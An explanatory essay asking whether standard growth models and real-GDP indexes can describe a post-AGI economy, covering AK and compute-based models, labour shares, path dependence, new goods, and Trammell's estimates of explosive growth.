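# Can standard economics describe a post-AGI world if wealth, consumption and prices change meaning?

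## What do standard economic models of a post-AGI world assume?

Post-AGI economics studies how production, incomes and living standards would work once firms, governments and households use artificial general intelligence (AGI) at scale. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work that people can do. Nobody has observed a post-AGI economy, so economists reason about it with models, most of which extend the growth theory that twentieth-century economists developed for industrial countries.

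Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, traces how the economy's scarce input has changed. Before the Industrial Revolution, it was land. Technology hardly changed, the land limited how many people could live from it, and human labour was not worth much. With industrialisation, labour became scarce because factories could multiply faster than workers. That scarcity pushed wages up, and living standards in the advanced economies rose about twentyfold. Korinek argues that AI and robots could make labour reproducible as well, which would remove the bottleneck that growth theory was built around.

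Having AGI is different from having a post-AGI economy. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) ties economic transformation to both the skill of individual AI agents and how well they coordinate. Imas, who directs work on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, remarks that agents' abilities have grown exponentially while the wider economy looks much as it did. The question is pressing now because AI is part of the way to AGI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models averaged 65% on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the group's standard for employees.

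### The parts of a growth model

A growth model begins with a production function, a rule that relates quantities of inputs to a quantity of output. It is usually written Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, L is labour (human work), and K is capital (produced assets used in production, such as machines, buildings and software). More of either input yields more output, but each extra machine adds less than the one before if the workforce stays the same. Doubling both inputs doubles output, a property economists call constant returns to scale. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a guide for readers outside economics, Trammell and Korinek (2020) justify this property by imagining a second earth with the same people and machines, which ought to produce as much as the first.

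If firms compete, the same function also determines who earns what. Each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. A firm that paid a worker less would lose her to a rival that could offer slightly more and still profit. Under constant returns, these payments add up exactly to output. The labour share is the fraction of output paid as wages. In rich countries it has long been near two thirds, with about a third going to the owners of capital.

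People consume part of the output, using it directly to satisfy their wants, and invest the rest by adding it to the capital stock. Households care about consumption, and a utility function assigns higher numbers to the situations they prefer. Marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of spending, falls as spending rises, which is one reason to save in a good year for a lean one. Saving builds wealth, which is the market value of the assets a household owns and, in the model, a claim on future goods. Property rights determine who owns which machines and who keeps the income from them. Prices adjust until buyers want exactly the quantities that sellers offer.

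These models usually have a single good, which can be consumed or invested. It is also the numeraire, the good in whose units the model states every wage and price. This simplification is defensible if preferences are homothetic, meaning that richer and poorer people facing the same prices split their budgets in the same proportions.

Adding machines alone has not kept industrial economies growing. In the common Cobb–Douglas production function, capital earns a fixed share of income. If that share is a third, doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, while twice as many machines wear out each year. Eventually, all new investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. Sustained growth in output per person, at roughly 2% a year, has required technology that makes each worker more productive.

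### Growth when machines can build machines

AGI changes this arithmetic because machines can do the workers' part. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later and more technical review, begins with the extreme case in which a machine is a perfect substitute for a person. Output is then Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, and B is what each worker contributes. As the machines multiply, BL becomes negligible relative to AK. This leaves the AK model, Y = AK, in which output is proportional to capital alone.

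Let K be the stock of capital, A the output each unit of capital produces in a year, s the fraction of output that goes into new capital, and d the fraction of capital that wears out in a year. The economy gains sAK of capital and loses dK, so capital and output both grow at the rate sA − d. If s = 0.2, A = 0.5 and d = 0.05, a hundred machines produce 50 units of output. People consume 40 and save 10, five machines wear out, and the next year starts with 105. Growth stays at 5% a year because each added machine is as productive as the first. If A doubles to 1, the hundred machines produce 100 units, people save 20, five machines still wear out, and growth is 15%. The growth rate triples because depreciation doesn't change. Growth of 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, would take an A of 1.75 at the same saving rate. Each machine could then build a copy of itself in about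 seven months.

People don't have to save a fifth of output. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the long-run growth rate when households choose how much to save. It is (A − ρ − d)/η, where ρ is the rate at which people discount future utility and η measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. With A still at 0.5, d still at 0.05 and ρ at 0.05, households save half of output if η is 2, and the economy grows at 20% a year. If η is 4, they save three tenths and it grows at 10%, because people who expect to gain little from getting even richer have less reason to save. So even when machines do all the production, the growth rate depends on what people want, and on "consumption" being something they can want more or less of.

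In this economy, the labour share can fall toward zero without any worker taking a pay cut. Suppose human work contributes 100 units a year and A is 0.5. With 100 machines, output is 150 and two thirds of it goes to wages. With 10,000 machines, output is 5,100 and wages are still 100, or just under 2%. Trammell and Korinek leave open whether wages would in fact hold steady. Wages rise if people and machines are close but imperfect substitutes, because more machines then make human work a little more valuable. They can fall if owners shift capital from equipment that helps workers to robots that replace them.

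Land or some other fixed input could also hold wages down, but it would still allow fast growth. In the version of the model with land, once machines can replace labour, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by land's share of income. With a land share of 5%, progress of 1% a year gives growth of 20% a year. Before machines could replace labour, when capital earned a third of income and all other inputs were fixed, the same progress gave growth of 1.5%.

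### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

The AK model treats labour as a single quantity, whereas *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, divides production into many kinds of work, each of which people or computers can do. Computers need α units of compute (computing capacity) to match one unit of human work, and α differs from one kind of work to another.

Restrepo first assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work on the list. This is his definition of AGI, a recipe for turning raw compute into any useful work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) commend him in *Discussion*, their response to the paper, for defining AGI in economic terms. The definition includes physical work, with energy and machinery counted as part of compute, and work that seems to need a human being, such as therapy. Restrepo grants that a machine therapist may lack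 the human touch, but thinks that one which never tires, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour would make up for it. He therefore treats the human touch as a reason for α to be high, but not infinite. He also assumes that compute, though finite at any date, grows without limit.

The model then depends on a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work or its marginal value also grows indefinitely. Restrepo suggests food and energy production, logistics, science and national security as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy expands, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests that this includes the arts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and, probably, academic economics.

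Computers eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did one such task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew with compute. The value of doing a little more of it would rise until it was worth using compute on it, which is possible because α is finite. Some supplementary work may never reach that point, and people may keep doing it.

Once compute does some of every bottleneck task, human work has an exact equivalent. If an hour of an engineer's work would take 20 units of compute to replicate, hiring her for an hour is the same as owning 20 more units. People and computers can then go into one sum. Leaving aside supplementary work, which adds only a bounded amount, output is

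Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate the whole workforce, and A is now output per unit of compute. Before AGI, machines and people multiplied one another's usefulness. Afterwards they simply add up, and as Q grows this becomes the AK model again with compute in the place of capital. Output grows as fast as compute does. If AGI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute by a constant factor, but without running off to infinity.

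A worker earns A times the compute needed to replicate her work, because employing her saves that compute. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, since otherwise computers would have replaced them. The labour share is at most H/(Q + H), which tends to zero. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, that the long-run limit may be near 10⁵⁴, and that a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the top figure, eight billion brains come to about 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of 10⁵⁴.

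It is large compared with 10²¹, however. On Restrepo's numbers, all the computers in the world today match between a thousand and a hundred thousand people, so the limit could be some way off even if AGI arrived tomorrow. Trammell and Korinek use a lower figure for the brain, 10¹⁵, and estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. If that growth continued, it would equal eight billion brains after roughly eight years on their figure for the brain, or sixteen on Restrepo's highest. Only then would the ceiling on the labour share fall to a half.

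Restrepo's most surprising result is that workers as a group do not lose. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way. Under constant returns, the value of their output would equal their old wages. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize total output, so total wages after AGI must be at least what they were before. The argument applies to total wages, not to each person's, and Restrepo notes that it requires compute and skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the old way of producing also uses land, producers in the zone have to bid for it against the AGI economy, and the proof fails.

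Labour's share of income can also fall over a much shorter period without reducing total labour income. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the US labour share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, while GDP ends up 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Total labour income hardly changes, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Tabarrok (2026) takes this as the central lesson in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*.

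Restrepo's conclusions depend on more than his two stated premises. He also assumes that the list of valuable work is given in advance, that markets are competitive, and that the economy always gets the most output it can from its people and computers. In his model, compute grows for reasons outside the model, and a unit of work counts the same whether a person or a machine did it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes this last assumption. If AI agents do more work than people can check, some of their output will look useful without being useful, which the paper calls "counterfeit utility". Output measured in the usual way could then grow in step with compute while usefulness grew more slowly.

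### Three ways for such a model to fail

Objections to these models differ in how much of the model they would change. The mildest is that a parameter has the wrong value. Korinek and colleagues put different numbers into one set of equations and find GDP in 2030 anywhere from 1.6% to 32% above its path without AI. Someone who thinks 1.6% is too low can keep the model and enter other numbers.

A model fails more seriously when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) keeps Restrepo's framework but assumes that computers can never take over one essential kind of physical work. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, the labour share then settles at a positive constant instead of zero. This result holds only if "never" is meant strictly. In Bara's numerical example, computers can do the physical work, but it takes ten million times as much compute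 as cognitive work. The labour share falls to a half after about 12 years, stays there for about eighty more, and then goes to zero. Bara and Restrepo disagree about the future of wages, but they mean the same things by labour, compute and output.

The most serious problem arises when a concept no longer refers to anything definite. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) raises the possibility that an AI system shapes people's wants while satisfying them. It would then be unclear which wants a household's utility function should record, and a better estimate of η would not help. Much of what Ruan says about post-AGI value poses a less serious problem. For example, a price that has diverged from human benefit may be a poor guide to it, but the price is still well defined.

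Whether standard economics can describe a post-AGI world depends mainly on whether its concepts fail in this way, a question the AI researcher Jan Kulveit has accused post-AGI economics of overlooking. The models above contain several concepts that might fail. Korinek himself expects the line between ordinary capital and intelligent machines to blur. Restrepo's result that workers do not lose depends on comparing wages before and after AGI in units of Y, so Y must be the same thing at both dates. It is the same in the model, which has one good and a fixed list of work that produces it. In an actual economy, most goods on sale after AGI could be ones that nobody can buy today, and someone would have to decide how much of the old Y they amount to.

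## Does real consumption still measure how well off people are when new goods appear?

Statisticians meet a smaller version of this problem every year, because no economy produces quite the same list of things twice. They have no common unit in which to add tonnes of wheat to hours of music, so they average growth rates instead. Each good's growth counts in proportion to its share of consumers' spending:

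g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here g is the growth of real consumption, gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is that good's share of spending. If people spend 90% of their budget on food and 10% on music, and in one year they consume 5% more food and 1% more music, real consumption grows by 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%. Real GDP is an index of the same kind that also covers investment and government spending.

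Spending shares change, so the weights used to calculate real growth have to change too. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates growth between neighbouring years using weights from both, then links the results into a series. According to BEA's *Chain-type indexes*, this removes a bias caused by fixed weights. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme example in which the oceans are turned into orange juice. Output valued at the old price of juice would be enormous, but people would have gained only free juice.

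### When growth in the index equals growth in utility

Spending shares are sensible weights because prices reflect what people want. A shopper who budgets well gets the same extra utility from the last dollar she spends on each good. If a concert ticket costs ten times as much as a loaf and she buys both, one more concert must be worth ten more loaves to her. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utilities.

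If preferences are also homothetic, meaning that rich and poor split their budgets in the same proportions, the index measures utility exactly. An economist can then choose a utility function U for which multiplying every quantity by some number multiplies U by the same number. U is only a way of ranking bundles of goods, and Trammell cautions that doubling U does not mean doubling anybody's happiness.

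The proof is short. Write xᵢ for the quantity of good i and Uᵢ for its marginal utility. Since prices are proportional to marginal utilities, good i's share of spending is

σᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ / (U₁x₁ + … + Uₙxₙ)

If every quantity rises by 1%, utility rises by 1% of U₁x₁ + … + Uₙxₙ, because each good contributes its marginal utility times the amount added. Homotheticity implies that utility also rises by exactly 1% of U. The sum in the denominator must therefore equal U, and the share becomes σᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ/U. If each good i instead grows at its own rate gᵢ, it adds Uᵢxᵢgᵢ to utility, or σᵢgᵢ as a fraction of U. Summing σᵢgᵢ over all goods gives g, the growth of real consumption.

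Applied to a whole population, the argument also requires everyone to have the same preferences. Each person then buys a larger or smaller version of the same bundle, so each person's spending shares match the national ones. Preferences must also stay the same over time, or U would be a different function at the end than at the start.

Under these conditions, the order in which the goods grow does not matter. U depends only on the quantities people have now, so an index that follows U must as well.

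### Path dependence

Nobody's preferences are homothetic. Trammell's example is that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Economists have known since the nineteenth century that the share of the budget spent on food falls as income rises, a pattern called Engel's law. Oulton (2007), in *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem*, cites food shares of 62% for a workman's household in Saxony in 1857, and of 25% for British households in 1975 and 15% in 1999.

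As a result, the cost of living can change by different amounts for rich and poor households. In Oulton's illustration, the price of food rises by 20%. A household that spends 60% of its budget on food then needs nearly 12% more income to be as well off as before, while one that spends 15% needs at most 3% more.

Another consequence is path dependence, meaning that the index's final value depends on the order of changes as well as on where they end. Suppose the number of concerts rises by 20%. If concerts have 10% of spending, this adds 2% to real consumption. If their share has already reached 50%, perhaps because food has become plentiful and cheap, the same increase adds 10%. So an economy that gets its extra concerts before its extra food has a lower final index than one that gets them afterwards, even though both end with the same food and concerts. Food also adds slightly less to the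 index when concerts come first, because concerts then have a slightly larger share of spending while food is growing.

The index could even show growth after an economy gains food, gains concerts, loses the extra food and then loses the extra concerts, although every quantity is back where it started. Oulton traces discussion of this defect to Irving Fisher in 1927, who referred to much earlier work. The defect can be ruled out in general only if preferences are homothetic, so that every income elasticity equals one and a 1% rise in income always raises spending on each good by 1%.

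Index-number theorists had set out the problem fully by the 1970s. Samuelson and Swamy (1974), in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, surveyed the theory and derived neat results for the homothetic case, the only one in which they thought a single cost-of-living index made economic sense. But they called homotheticity a "Santa Claus hypothesis" and wrote, "If only it were as realistic as it is elegant!" (both quoted in Hillinger 2002, *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement*). Trammell thinks that most economists have since forgotten the point. Those who work on long-run growth nearly always assume common, homothetic preferences, so the problem cannot arise in their models.

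### Food and string quartets

For the past, the corrections to real consumption are noticeable but not enormous. *Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2022) allows for the way American spending patterns change with income. This lowers estimated growth between 1955 and 2019 by 0.18 percentage points a year and raises the estimate of real consumption in 1955 by about a tenth. Trammell's essay and *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) both use an example with two goods to show that new goods can distort measured real consumption far more.

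The economy begins with food alone, and the quantity of food grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once there are enough performances to matter, they grow by 1% a year. Total utility is the utility from food plus the utility from quartets, and each has a ceiling, since no quantity of apples gives a person infinite utility in one day. The utility from a quantity c of either good is

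u(c) = ū − (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (θ − 1)

where ū is the ceiling, θ is a number above 1 that governs how utility approaches it, and c̄ is a constant chosen so that none of the good gives no utility. With a ceiling of 1 and θ = 2, this simplifies to c/(1 + c). One unit of food gives a utility of 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and ninety-nine give 0.99.

Such preferences cannot be homothetic. Compare a bundle with 0.1 units of each good to a bundle with one unit of food and no quartets. The mixed bundle gives a utility of 0.18 and the food gives 0.5, so people prefer the food. If both bundles are a hundred times larger, the mixed bundle gives 1.82 and the food gives only 0.99, so people prefer the mixed bundle. People therefore shift from food towards variety as they get richer, even if prices stay the same.

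Suppose that people have nine units of food when quartets, at 0.01 units, reach a tenth of spending. The economy then develops as follows.

| Years later | Units of food | Quartets' share of spending | Growth of real consumption | Utility with quartets | Utility from food alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% | 4.6% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 103 | 63% | 2.5% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1,184 | 97% | 1.1% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
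| 200 | about 156,000 | nearly 100% | 1.0% | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The quantity of food grows as fast as before. But when people have plenty of food, doubling the quantity cuts its marginal utility, and so its relative price, to about a quarter. Spending on food therefore halves relative to spending on quartets. As the weight in the index shifts to quartets, which grow slowly, measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Over the first century in the table, real consumption rises about fourteenfold. Without quartets it would have risen 131-fold, even though people would have been worse off, with the same amount of food but no music.

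The shift in spending is an example of the Baumol effect, in which industries with slow productivity growth tend to take a growing share of the economy. Baqaee and Burstein (2021) calculate in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* that American productivity (output per unit of all inputs together) grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014, and would have grown by 78% if industries had kept their 1947 shares. For people with today's preferences, they calculate that the growth was worth 47% if spending moved only because people became richer or their tastes changed. This figure is lower because much of the growth came early on, in things that people now care less about. So the official index can err in either direction, overstating progress in this calculation and understating it in the quartets economy.

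Trammell then supposes that quartet performances dwindle to nothing at the end of the century. Quartets account for 97% of spending when the decline begins, so losing them lowers the index by about 97%, to less than half its level before quartets were invented. Yet people have 131 times as much food as they had then, and no less of anything else. If nobody had invented quartets, the economy would have reached the same quantities with an index 131 times its starting level.

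Trammell and Jones reject the defence that GDP is meant to measure production, not welfare. The example supports them because, in Trammell's version, the economy with quartets produces all the food that the other economy does and music as well, yet its measured output is lower.

### Goods that no income could have bought

Path dependence on its own can be remedied, at least for a given list of goods. Oulton describes an index, named after the economist A. A. Konüs, that fixes a level of utility and tracks the cheapest way of reaching it as prices change. Its weights are the shares of spending that people would have at that level, and the order of events doesn't affect it. The index gives a definite answer once someone chooses whose standard of living to use as the fixed level. When Oulton estimated such indexes for 70 groups of British products between 1974 and 2004, the choice of year for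 that level made a significant difference.

New goods limit what this remedy can do. In the quartets economy, people could reach a utility of 0.9 both before and after the invention, so it makes sense to ask how much cheaper that standard of living has become. But no amount of spending before the invention could have bought a utility of 1.03, because food alone never gives more than 1.

In the recorded talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society in which horses are the only good. Its economists would find that utility rises with consumption towards a ceiling. A middle-class person in a rich country today seems to be above that ceiling, but it would be absurd to conclude that her consumption is more than infinite. Someone who alone had a million horses might enjoy his rank even without medicine, so Trammell supposes that everyone has a million horses. His intuition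 is that the person in the middle of that society would be worse off than the middle-class person today.

Correcting the inflation rate can account for a new good only if some level of income would make a person equally happy without it. Many economists would say that measured inflation is too high and that a better figure would fix the comparison, and the usual way to find that figure is to ask what this income would be. The method works for a loaf of bread twice the size of the old one, since a shopper could have bought two old loaves. If no income would be enough, there is no correct figure to find. Better measurement of inflation cannot supply an exchange rate between a florin in Renaissance Italy and a dollar today if some of what the dollar buys was unobtainable at any price.

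The argument requires only that some new goods be poor substitutes for old ones. Standard growth models with an expanding range of products assume that enough of the old products can always make up for missing the new ones. Trammell accepts that this is true of many products, but medicine is a strong candidate for an exception. Trammell and Jones mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth.

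New goods also affect how much people save, and therefore how fast an automated economy grows. Korinek and Suh's growth formula depends on η, the speed at which marginal utility falls. In Trammell's model, marginal utility depends on consumption per product, so if the range of products doubles along with consumption, an extra dollar is worth as much as before. In the earlier example, η was 2 and the economy grew at 20% a year. If the range of products expanded by 5% a year, households would choose growth of 25%, counted in machines, and save 60% of output instead of half. Economists who infer η from interest rates and consumption growth, but leave out new products, underestimate it. Their estimates make people seem more willing to keep accumulating than they would be if the range of products stopped growing.

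### Errors that better statistics could correct

Most complaints about GDP concern problems other than new goods. Free software gets no weight because its price is zero, however much people value it. A meal adds more to GDP when a restaurant cooks it than when the diner cooks it at home. A buyer with market power can hold a price below what the last unit is worth to her, so her spending understates how much she values the good. Better weather improves people's lives without anyone buying or selling it. Even for ordinary goods, statisticians observe prices and quantities at intervals and have to estimate what happened in between.

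In each of these cases, a price or a quantity is missing or wrong, and researchers could in principle correct it. They can ask people in surveys how much money they would accept to give up a free product for a month, as the GDP-B project does, and they can estimate the value of home cooking. Trammell argues that if people share the same homothetic preferences, making all such corrections would make real GDP a perfect measure of prosperity.

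The repairs would not help with the quartets, because that example contains no measurement error. Statisticians know every price and quantity at every moment, and quartets start out so scarce that the statisticians miss no benefit from the first performances. Baqaee and Burstein also distinguish wrong prices, which better price data can fix, from non-homothetic preferences, which make the observed spending shares the wrong weights however accurately anyone records them.

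These two problems are easy to confuse when thinking about AI. If chatbots provide free advice that people used to pay for, GDP will miss some of the benefit, but a good survey could measure it. If AI leads to goods that raise the upper limit on utility, measured growth in real consumption might slow even as people's lives improve, and a perfect survey would not fix this.

### More goods and slower growth

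Trammell extends the quartets example to a long list of goods. Food grows at 5% a year, quartets at 5/2%, haircuts at 5/3%, and so on. The only uncertainty is how many of these goods people will invent. If they stop after n goods, spending gradually moves to the slowest-growing one, and long-run growth is (5/n)% a year, which is 2.5% with two goods and 0.5% with ten. Each further invention makes people better off, because they keep everything they had and gain something new, but it also lowers long-run growth. In this example, the more prosperous a possible future is, the lower its real GDP.

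Trammell admits that the example is contrived, because every new good in it grows more slowly than all the earlier ones. Actual inventions don't always follow this pattern. Semiconductors are recent and have grown very fast, while musical performance is ancient and has hardly sped up.

He gives two reasons why variety might still slow measured growth. First, research effort is limited, and more products spread it more thinly. If researchers who could raise productivity by 5% a year in one industry have to cover n industries, each industry gets (5/n)%, the same long-run growth rate as before. Some growth models already use this mechanism to explain why growth hasn't accelerated even though the number of researchers has risen so much. Second, producers often learn by making things. They make few units of a new good while it is still expensive, so they may cut its cost more slowly than that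 of a good already in mass production.

Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, also uses new goods to explain why measured growth has been so steady. Most growth theories derive a steady rate from an exponential rise in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. In Horii's theory, a constant number of new goods arrives each year, and measured growth stays steady because of how their prices and quantities change afterwards. If something like this is right, a smooth GDP curve is weak evidence about how fast the underlying technology is advancing.

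The effect would remain even if machines could do all human work. Such machines might make every existing good abundant and also make new goods possible. If people moved their spending to the new goods, and output of those grew slowly, measured growth could be modest even in a fully automated economy. This bottleneck differs from the one that economists who doubt AI will bring explosive growth often cite, which is work that only people can do. But people might instead come to prefer goods whose output machines can increase especially fast, and growth would then be higher than the one-good models imply. Trammell still treats very fast growth as a natural central case if machines come to do everything.

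### Countries, decades and possible futures

GDP has a good record as a guide to how well off people are. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) lists three uses: falls in GDP can indicate a recession, long-run trends show how much better off people are than their parents, and international comparisons show where people live best. A draft of the United Nations' new international standard for national accounts notes, however, that compilers routinely advise against treating GDP as a direct measure of wellbeing. Trammell still accepts the correlations behind all three uses. Someone assigned to a random country should nearly always hope for one with a high GDP.

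All three would also hold in the world of the (5/n)% example. At any date, countries with higher GDP can afford more of the goods then on sale, so they are better off. If bad weather or a slump cuts the output of every good by about 10% every other year, people are better off in the years with higher GDP. Technology and GDP also both improve over the centuries. An economist in that world would find that GDP and prosperity move together in all three comparisons, but would be wrong to infer that a future with faster growth would be better.

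Her evidence is misleading because it never compares histories in which different goods appeared. Countries at one date can buy much the same goods, and the list hardly changes over a few years. It changes a great deal over centuries, but she sees only the one history that happened. Suppose one future has two goods and another has five. At their long-run rates, real consumption grows about twelvefold in a century in the first and less than threefold in the second. GDP rises along with prosperity in both, so people who see only their own future can't tell that the slower-growing one is better.

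Trammell's examples show that GDP can rank futures wrongly, but not that it usually does. How often it would fail depends on how many new goods are unlike the old ones and how fast their production grows, and nobody knows either for goods that don't exist yet. Trammell believes the association between GDP and how well off people are is weak over horizons of twenty years or more, but he doesn't calculate it, because that would take an agreed set of probabilities for all the ways technology might develop.

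This problem therefore affects some of the models from the start of this inquiry more than others. Korinek, Jones and colleagues compare scenarios for American GDP in 2030 with and without AI. That is only a few years ahead, and most of what people buy will still be familiar, so the index should work about as well for these scenarios as it does now. Growth rates alone give much less support to a claim that one path for AI would leave people richer than another by the end of the century.

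Restrepo's result that workers as a group do not lose can be derived without the index. Suppose that, at post-AGI prices, the basket of goods that a cross-section of workers used to make was worth more than their new wages. A firm could then hire them, have them make the basket in the old way, and sell it at a profit. Competition rules that out, so total wages must be enough to buy the old basket, whatever else is on sale. The argument relies on Restrepo's conditions but does not assume that preferences are homothetic. It does not show how much better off the workers would be.

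## What do forecasts of explosive growth predict, and what could be measured instead?

Forecasts of explosive growth are nearly always forecasts of real GDP, so they depend on which goods people are buying when growth speeds up. The usual argument starts from the AK model, in which robots build robots and growth depends on how many robots each robot can build in a year. Better technology raises that number, so growth keeps speeding up until the number reaches a physical limit.

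Trammell uses the octopus, an intelligent animal that can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, to estimate how high that limit could be. He treats this rate as a lower bound for robots, and probably a loose one, because there is no reason to think that evolution made octopuses reproduce as fast as physics permits. Each egg also has to build a whole octopus by itself, whereas robots could share the work along a specialised supply chain. If a fifth of output went into new robots, this rate would mean growth of 5,000,000% a year, more than a million times the world economy's recent rate of about 3%. Robots, like octopuses, would eventually run short of raw materials, but Trammell cites an argument by Davidson and Hadshar that the robot population would probably reach something like this speed first.

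### From robots to real GDP

Robots are easy to count, but real GDP is an average over many different goods. The argument holds only if that average grows explosively whenever the production of every good does.

If robots improved equally at making every good, relative prices would never change, and the index would grow in step with the robots' total output whatever people chose to buy. Preferences matter once some goods become cheaper faster than others. The argument still holds if preferences are homothetic, because the index then follows utility. If people end up with at least 1,000 times as much of every good, the index rises at least 1,000-fold, whichever goods became abundant first.

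Without homothetic preferences, path dependence returns. Rapid growth in the quantity of a good moves the index enormously if it happens when the good accounts for half of all spending, but hardly at all if it happens once people have as much of the good as they want.

### A model in which every good becomes free

Trammell has built a model in which this happens to every good in turn. He compares it to what has happened with books. Anyone can now open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so the output of old stories has in effect already exploded. But people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

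The model has an endless list of goods, ordered by when each becomes free. A good that will become free in i years has a price of i, so its price falls steadily to zero, and the amount of it that one unit of effort can produce, 1/i, rises to infinity. Consuming a quantity x of any one good gives a utility of 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1, and the marginal utility is e^(−x).

Everyone has a budget of ¼ to spend at each moment. A shopper spreads hers so that marginal utility per unit of money, e^(−x)/i, is equal across everything she buys. Trying the value 1 for this ratio gives

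x = −ln i

She therefore buys a good only when it is less than a year from becoming free, and buys more of it as that date approaches. Her spending on each good is its price times its quantity, −i ln i. Her total spending on all the goods between i = 0 and i = 1 is exactly ¼, so the value 1 was correct.

Each good's share of spending is its cost divided by the budget:

σ = −4i ln i

Since i falls by one each year, the quantity −ln i rises by 1/i a year. As a proportion of the quantity, this is a growth rate of

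g = 1/(−i ln i)

The share times the growth rate is 4 for every good, because the two expressions in i cancel. For a numerical example, we can divide the goods that people buy into a hundred slices, each covering a hundredth of a year.

| Time until free | Quantity of each good | Slice's share of spending | Growth in quantity | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 0.11 | 0.38% | 1,055% a year | 4 points |
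| 0.5 years | 0.69 | 1.39% | 289% a year | 4 points |
| 0.1 years | 2.30 | 0.92% | 434% a year | 4 points |
| 0.05 years | 3.00 | 0.60% | 668% a year | 4 points |

A hundred slices contribute 4 percentage points each, so real consumption grows 400% every year. Measured growth never speeds up, even though the output of every good goes to infinity. Spending on a good peaks between four and five months before the good becomes free, then falls to zero.

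The 400% figure depends on how quickly goods go from first purchase to free. If that took a century instead of a year, measured growth would be 4% a year. Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since new kinds of goods replaced population growth as the main source of world growth. Horii's theory has looser conditions for steady growth. Each good must become cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people must spend only a limited share of their budgets on very old goods.

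Even if a good's output accelerates without limit, its share of spending can fall fast enough to cancel its rising growth rate in the index. In Trammell's model, this happens because the utility of each good has a ceiling, and people sharply cut their spending on a good as they approach that ceiling. A slice of goods adds its 4 points only in the one year in which people buy it. Trammell expects the same general pattern if productivity follows a different accelerating path. If the share stayed constant, accelerating output would keep raising measured growth, however small the share. If people always spent 1% of their budget on food, for example, food output growing at 1,000% a year would add 10 percentage points to measured growth, and at 10,000% a year it would add 100.

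Measured growth in this model depends on how many goods go through the cycle each year, so it could still explode if the cycle sped up. If AI made the whole timetable run a hundred times faster, a hundred times as many goods would become free each year, and measured growth would be 40,000%. Trammell considers a similar argument about the real economy, in which robots working at a hundred times human speed do in ten years what people would have done in a thousand. He finds the argument powerful but sees two gaps in it. Researchers may be unable to speed up some technical development by working in parallel, which may limit how fast economic history can proceed. Robots could also change which goods people invent, as well as how soon they invent them.

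### Trammell's odds

Trammell thinks machines will probably come to do everything. If they do, he considers growth at something like the octopus rate, six or seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's, a natural central case. But he is very unsure. His interquartile range for peak growth, which he thinks has a 50% chance of containing the answer, runs from one to twelve orders of magnitude above today's.

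The range is wide partly because slow adoption and regulation could hold growth back for two or three decades. Another reason is that 25 years of 30% annual growth would multiply GDP about 700-fold, in some sense a larger gap than that between subsistence and a middle-class life today. Trammell says he has no idea how people that rich would weigh more variety against more of the same.

That range applies only if machines do everything. He also gives a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP growth before the growth rate has risen tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, uncongested roads and flight paths, some aspects of governance, and the human touch. Adding a quarter of the remaining ⅔ to that ⅓ gives a ½ chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. His median is therefore a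 peak of about ten times today's rate, or around 30% a year, the usual threshold for calling growth explosive.

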